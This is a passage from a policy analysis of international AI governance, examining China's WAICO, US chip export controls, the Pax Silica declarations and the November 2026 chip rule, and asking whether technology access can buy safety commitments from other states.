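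More use of AI also gives a government more to regulate. A country that gets outside help to build large data centres, but none to supervise them, becomes more attractive to developers who want to avoid supervision elsewhere. This is an argument for attaching safety support to the largest projects. Withholding training in AI from poor countries would do little to stop developers from moving there, since most of the people trained will never work on a frontier model.

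Kazakhstan adopted an AI law before it joined WAICO, and a Russian AI law took effect on 1 September 2026, before Russia accepted the agreement. Membership obligations therefore cannot explain either law. If WAICO later published a model law, an assessor would have to separate the countries that changed their rules because of it from those that had already changed them.

### The demand for a say in the rules

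Developing countries object that others ask them to accept standards they did not help write, and more training cannot answer that objection. The representative of Antigua made this complaint in calling FATF the creation of a few rich countries. Brazil long resisted the NPT as discriminatory, and is now a founding member of WAICO. Madiyev made the point more politely by listing influence over AI rules among the things countries compete for.

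UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a speech in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He added that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI. For states outside that handful, a say in the rules may itself be a reason to join. Offering it costs the sponsor little and, unlike shipping chips, does not make anyone's AI more dangerous.

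It is unclear how much say WAICO's members will have. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps the treaty's records. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promised to run WAICO on the principle of joint consultation and said more members would be welcome, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. But a state that relies on China for training and technology might hesitate to vote against it, even with an equal vote. Regional offices, such as the one Kazakhstan has bid for, could make WAICO a little harder for China to control by placing staff in several countries.

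The objection also affects which safety rules could work. A founding member that helped design a test of dangerous models would find it harder to call the test a foreign imposition, but it would also have more chances to weaken the test before agreeing to it. Those who want strict rules quickly will therefore prefer that a small group write them, while those who want many states to follow the rules afterwards have reason to include more states in the drafting.

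### What a cheap signature reveals

Suppose membership of an AI organisation is worth 2 to a government, in better-trained officials and good relations with the host, and signing costs it 0.5 in fees and staff time. It signs and gains 1.5. If the organisation then requires a testing law that costs the government 3 to enforce, it loses 1.5 by staying and obeying, so it would rather leave, or pass the law and not enforce it. We can infer from its signature only that membership was worth more than 0.5. To predict compliance, we would have to know whether membership was worth more than 3.5, and whether the government thought others would catch it cheating and take the benefits away.

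WAICO's 38 signatures show that many governments will join an AI organisation that offers help and influence and appears to ask little. It is unclear how much the offer of help contributed, because friendly relations with China and the wish for a voice in the rules would also have encouraged the same countries to join. WAICO has no known safety obligation for its members to meet, so their conduct cannot be used as proof that support leads states to comply.

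An organization that starts with easy terms can add stricter ones later. In the late 1990s, FATF offered countries technical help before it threatened any of them, and the nuclear suppliers tightened their conditions decades after the first exports. WAICO could do the same. For example, it could keep its basic courses open to everyone but reserve access to large Chinese computing clusters for members that passed a testing law and let outsiders check it. Members that had joined for the courses might resist, and China would have to accept checks on its own developers if it wanted the rule to look fair.

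Such a change would produce better evidence than the signing ceremony did, because researchers could see which members passed the law, which enforced it and which gave up the computing power instead. If the order in which countries received the offer had little to do with their politics, researchers could also roughly measure the offer's effect by comparing early recipients with later ones.

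## Access to American chips and models as an inducement

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and run many of its most capable models. Under published designs for AI agreements, only states that accept safety rules would receive such technology. The United States already attaches conditions to access, mostly for reasons other than safety, and its record since January 2025 is the closest thing to a test of whether access can change what governments do.

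The US Commerce Department sets these conditions through export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or services may go to foreigners. It first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the restrictions to Middle Eastern countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

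### The three tiers of January 2025

In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. The rule would have required companies to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and, for the first time, to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

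Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes three groups of countries. About 25 embargoed destinations, above all China, could buy almost no advanced chips. Fewer than 20 close partners could buy them largely without restriction. Every other country could buy up to a limit.

The White House put the limit for this middle group at about 50,000 advanced chips per country, and a government could double it by reaching an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Data centre operators could also apply for separate allowances, which came with access and security conditions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the aim as supplying destinations willing to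 accept "certain safety and security mitigations". In practice, these were mainly precautions against theft and smuggling, and a government could not have obtained more chips by testing the models trained on them.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so nobody found out how many governments would have accepted its terms. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) summarises the administration's reasons as the burden on industry, the harm to American innovation and the offence to partners placed in a "second tier". That tier included Singapore, Israel, India and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Like FATF's first blacklist, the ranking caused resentment, but in this case many of the offended countries were allies.

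BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, companies in Singapore and several other countries bought advanced chips without a licence, and Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in those countries. The host governments had little reason to offer concessions for chips that their companies could buy anyway.

### What the Gulf states paid

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia did need licences, and each negotiated its own deal. When Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. According to the White House, the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and stop the technology from reaching others. It would also invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

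In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. By then Saudi Arabia had promised to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States, and the UAE $1.4 trillion over ten years. These totals cover far more than AI, and both states might have made some of the investments even without the chip sales.

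BIS went further with the UAE in July 2026, moving it into a more favourable group of countries. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that American chips still require a licence unless the buyer is a UAE government agency, a listed American company such as Microsoft or OpenAI, or an Emirati company that BIS has approved. BIS approved G42 and its subsidiary Core42 for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

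BIS justified the upgrade partly by the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of chips to forbidden users. Most of the other reasons were unrelated to AI. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February. The department also cited the UAE being the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States.

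It is therefore hard to tell whether the chips changed any policies, since a government that was already a close military partner may have received them as a reward for policies it would have followed anyway. There is better evidence of an effect on G42. It began removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and a company seldom gives up working suppliers without expecting something in return.

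According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), the UAE has also proposed a platform that would let others verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The platform resembles the chip registers in most strict proposals for AI agreements, but the UAE offered it because it wanted to keep buying chips. It would not show whether the model running on a chip was dangerous.

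### Packages from American suppliers

In July 2025 the White House announced another approach, now called the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies put together complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for sale abroad. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from companies under American ownership and control. No package may include a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). In return, the companies can get help with financing, easier export licences and introductions to foreign governments.

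The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026. Officials said this exceeded their expectations, while former officials told Politico that the department had expected far more. The applicants were suppliers seeking government help with their sales, so the number of applications doesn't measure how many countries wanted to buy.

The terms are commercial and include a rule against China. A foreign government that buys a package doesn't have to regulate AI in any particular way. As a concession to national pride, the department can let a "national champion", such as the French developer Mistral, supply the models for a package sold in its home country. GPPi also warns that the United States could make access to restricted chips or models depend on buying the rest of the package. That would tie customers more closely to American companies, but it would use up bargaining power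 that could have gone towards safety rules.

### Pax Silica: what signatories promise and receive

Pax Silica is the most ambitious American attempt to organise other states around AI technology. According to VOA (2026), Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure the countries they supply.

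Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* say they will cooperate on investment security, act against unfair trade practices and work together to enforce their rules on sensitive technology. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This wording does not oblige any signatory to approve a particular sale, and the declaration sets no quantity, price or date. It mentions trustworthy AI systems once, in general terms, and does not call for testing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that this reversed the diffusion rule's approach and that no licensing requirements had been attached so far.

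By August, Pax Silica had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible outcomes. The exceptions included a training scheme with Stanford University and a project to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. Bean also describes a proposed investment fund that would draw on SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE, so partners would supply money as well as receive benefits.

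A wider group of 35 countries signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. They plan to expand access to computing power and aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). The statement does not forbid safety laws, and it includes the phrase "secure and trusted" AI. Still, a government that took it seriously would be slower to pass the licensing laws that Trager and colleagues would require before a country could buy chips.

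The United States and nine partners signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November. In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, they agree on which technologies and infrastructure need protection and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five groups, on regulation that favours innovation, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and AI security and resilience. The declaration does not promise chips. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

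Pax Silica has the right members for a club that could exclude outsiders, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Taiwan also takes part. These suppliers and the United States have not agreed to sell only to countries with AI testing laws. If they all did, a country without such laws would have few alternative suppliers.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, two weeks before the Washington summit, the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it was placing export controls on the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the controls followed an Amazon researcher's discovery of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let people use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive had passed this on to the administration.

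The controls covered every foreign national, even those living in the United States. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its users, including Americans. It also pointed out that the jailbreak worked on models that had been on the market for months.

Export controls traditionally apply when something crosses a border, but the weights of these models never left the United States. Foreign customers sent requests over the internet and got answers. The department appears to have treated this access itself as an export, and as a "deemed export" when the foreign user was in the United States. Reddie notes that it is debatable whether existing law supports this.

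On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the block. He wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence. An annex listed these partners, which Reddie describes as major American firms and government agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. The controls ended on 30 June.

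Foreign governments could do nothing to meet these terms. Access depended on whether an organisation was on Lutnick's list, so a country could not have reconnected its hospitals or banks by passing a testing law. The phrase "trusted partners" also appears in the Pax Silica Declaration, where it seems to mean countries that have joined. For Mythos 5 the phrase meant particular organisations, and joining Pax Silica did not put a country's companies on the list.

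Thirty-five countries nevertheless signed the AI Opportunity statement on 25 June, while the controls were in force. The European Union joined Pax Silica the same day, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented this as an opportunity for European business. Most of these governments had probably decided to sign before the controls began, and signing committed them to little, so their signatures are weak evidence that the controls did not trouble them. By August, GPPi described greater urgency about digital independence in Europe and among other American partners, and a debate about restrictions on American models. This is an analyst's interpretation, and the urgency was already growing before June.

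Helberg offered partners some reassurance at the summit, saying that the government was managing the release of advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners around the world" would not come under attack. But Trump had earlier called Anthropic a "radical left" company and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after it refused to remove protections from its technology. A foreign minister could not easily tell how much of the cut-off was due to concern about cyberattacks and how much to that dispute. In either case, a country that had built public services on Fable 5 would have lost them. Dennis and colleagues had warned that suppliers might leave dependent states in this position.

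### The November chip rule

BIS's replacement for the diffusion rule was released on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it considered the risk of diversion to China unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add others, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Chips going to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

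BIS will consider each application separately. ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that BIS will look at how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The five governments can therefore improve their companies' chances by changing policy, which is how conditional access is meant to work, though the policies that count all concern keeping chips from China.

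Under a second part of the rule, a company needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

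National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later rents them to such customers. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ultimate owners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that if the operator can't or won't provide this information, the law will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

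Foreign data centres' demand for American chips was enough for the United States to impose a version of the customer checks in Scholefield and colleagues' draft treaty on them. But the checks require operators to find out whether a customer is Chinese, so a European company training a dangerous model would pass. The threshold is also too high to enforce a strict limit on training. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days.

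The rule may also face legal challenges. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export and supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

### Whether membership secures access

Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. BIS put Singapore on the list of five the next day.

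The American concern had some basis. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore went to other countries without entering Singapore. The United States was also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed said its business was lawful.

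Singapore was cooperating with the United States before the new rule. Its police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025, and it worked with American officials on an inspection at Megaspeed that June. After the rule, Wong offered to help the United States with further checks and said that Singapore knew exactly how the chips in its data centres were deployed. On 17 November, the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access. In a joint statement quoted in The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, two Singaporean ministries said they were seeking "trusted access" for the country's companies. Eleven months earlier, the Pax Silica Declaration had included an offer to try to provide such access.

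Two other signatories, the UAE and Israel, also face restrictions. In the UAE, only approved buyers are exempt from the licence requirement. Israeli companies that design advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized" designers, so factories need a licence to release those chips unless BIS has already approved the company. Malaysia, which is outside Pax Silica, got the same treatment as Singapore.

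Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were not subject to the new country licences, but they had been in the top tier of the diffusion rule before Pax Silica existed. Singapore and Israel had been in the middle tier, and nearly two years later Pax Silica membership had not brought either of them treatment equal to Japan's. The UAE is the only signatory that clearly improved its position, and it did so through its own bargain with the United States. Access seems to depend on an old alliance, a large payment or a low risk of diversion.

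Membership does not let a government buy chips freely, but it may still help a little. Singaporean officials know their American counterparts better because of it, and a proposed working group on secure trading hubs might eventually produce an exemption. Because BIS decides each licence separately, it could also approve Singapore's applications faster than Malaysia's.

Trump added another complication on 20 November when he said that American companies could build data centres abroad, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". He had not yet told White House staff about the idea, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, and it remained only a threat. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reports that he singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland, a member of Pax Silica.

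The remark matters because the November rule exempts American companies from the new licences. The simplest way for a Singaporean bank or university to use advanced chips in Singapore is therefore to rent them from an American data centre there. A heavy tax on such data centres would make such rentals scarcer and leave more customers dependent on licences. It would also undercut the AI Exports Program, which exists to sell American data centres and models abroad.

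### Safety, China and commerce

Commerce and security against China account for nearly all the conditions that the United States has set.

| Measure | What was at stake | What the United States asked for | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chips above a national limit | Export controls, secure data centres | Security against China |
| Gulf deals, from May 2025 | Large chip orders, later without licences for approved buyers | Protection against diversion, investment in the United States | Security and commerce |
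| AI Exports Program | Financing and easier licences for suppliers | Mostly American hardware, no Chinese models | Commerce and rivalry with China |
| Pax Silica | An effort to provide access | Cooperation on supply chains and enforcement | Commerce and security against China |
| Anthropic controls, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nothing that a foreign government could provide | Misuse in cyberattacks |
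| Chip rule, November 2026 | Chips for five countries, and for data centres with large Chinese customers | Effective export controls, customer checks | Security against China |

The Anthropic controls come closest to a safety measure, because they responded to what a model might help people do. They were also the only measure that gave foreign governments no way to improve their position by changing their own policies. No government has yet been offered American chips or models in return for accepting AI safety rules, so we cannot tell from this record how many would agree.

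### Why the offer is losing value

A government has to pay early to align with a supplier, while the benefits arrive over many years. In an invented example, a government must spend 20 at the start to meet the supplier's conditions, by setting up an inspection office and turning away Chinese customers, and then gains 8 a year from access for five years. If it trusts the supplier completely, it expects to gain 40. If it sees a 10 per cent chance each year after the first that access will end for good, it expects about 33. At 40 per cent it expects only about 18, so it refuses. American policy has changed often enough to make a 40 per cent risk imaginable. In 22 months, Singapore's companies faced an announced limit on chips, then no limit, then a licence requirement.

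Disagreement inside the American government makes further changes likely. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote its November rule, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports an open dispute between Treasury Secretary Bessent and the Commerce Department over chip exports. The opposition Democrats also won both chambers of Congress that month. A partner that reached an understanding with one department could not be sure that another would honour it.

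The United States has not firmly excluded China from advanced chips either. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for exports of certain advanced chips to China case by case. The terms (Federal Register, 2026) cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, and require buyers to screen remote users. Licensing data released by a congressional committee show that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These chips were less advanced than those sold to the Gulf, and not all of them were necessarily delivered. Still, G42 had accepted security conditions and cut its Chinese ties for an initial allowance of only 35,000 chips. Trump has since suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once better ones exist.

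Models are easier to replace than chips. GPPi notes that several Chinese open-weight models perform close to the frontier and cost less to run, and many countries already use them. A government that lost access to Fable 5 in June could have moved some of its work to a downloaded model, which no supplier can switch off. Some governments also want their own models. India is developing domestic systems, and the Carnegie Endowment expects American products to have to compete with them. These alternatives weaken a threat to withhold models far more than a threat to withhold chips, because training and running any model requires chips.

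States can also take help from both sides, as Kazakhstan does by belonging to both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization. In June the United States announced plans for a joint economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Because the United States wants those minerals, it is badly placed to set strict terms for access to its technology. Even the UAE, despite its concessions, was increasingly working with China on AI in March, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

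### What access can still buy

Governments have nevertheless responded quickly when the United States has threatened their supply of chips. Singapore offered to help with American checks within a day of the November announcement, and Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but neither Singapore nor Malaysia publicly refused to cooperate. Both behaved much like the financial centres on FATF's first blacklist, although Singapore had less to change.

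The concessions were also expensive. Chinese demand for rented chips has helped drive Southeast Asia's data centre boom, and CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* names operators that serve Chinese customers as the hardest hit. One adviser it quotes expects new projects with Chinese links to face months of delay, and says lenders will wait until they know when the chips will arrive. A law requiring developers to test their most powerful models would cost Malaysia far less, since it has no frontier developer. If Malaysia is willing to risk losing Chinese customers to keep its supply of chips, it would probably be willing to pass a testing law to keep that supply too.

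Chinese suppliers do not seem ready to replace American ones. Chinese companies themselves want American chips, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good or plentiful enough even for the domestic market. GPPi expects any American administration to continue using access as both a reward and a threat for as long as American developers keep their lead.

The main obstacle lies with the supplier. The United States has used access to chips to gain investment, support against Iran, customers for its companies and help in containing China. Each of these aims gives it a reason to overlook a customer's weak safety rules. A demand for testing would also fit poorly with the June statement's support for light regulation, and partners might ask why they should accept tests that American law did not require.

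If the administration wanted to try, it would have two early opportunities. BIS is taking comments on the chip rule until 19 January 2027 and could add a country's AI testing laws to the factors it considers in licence reviews. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. BIS could renew it on condition that both companies let outside experts test any powerful model trained on their chips.
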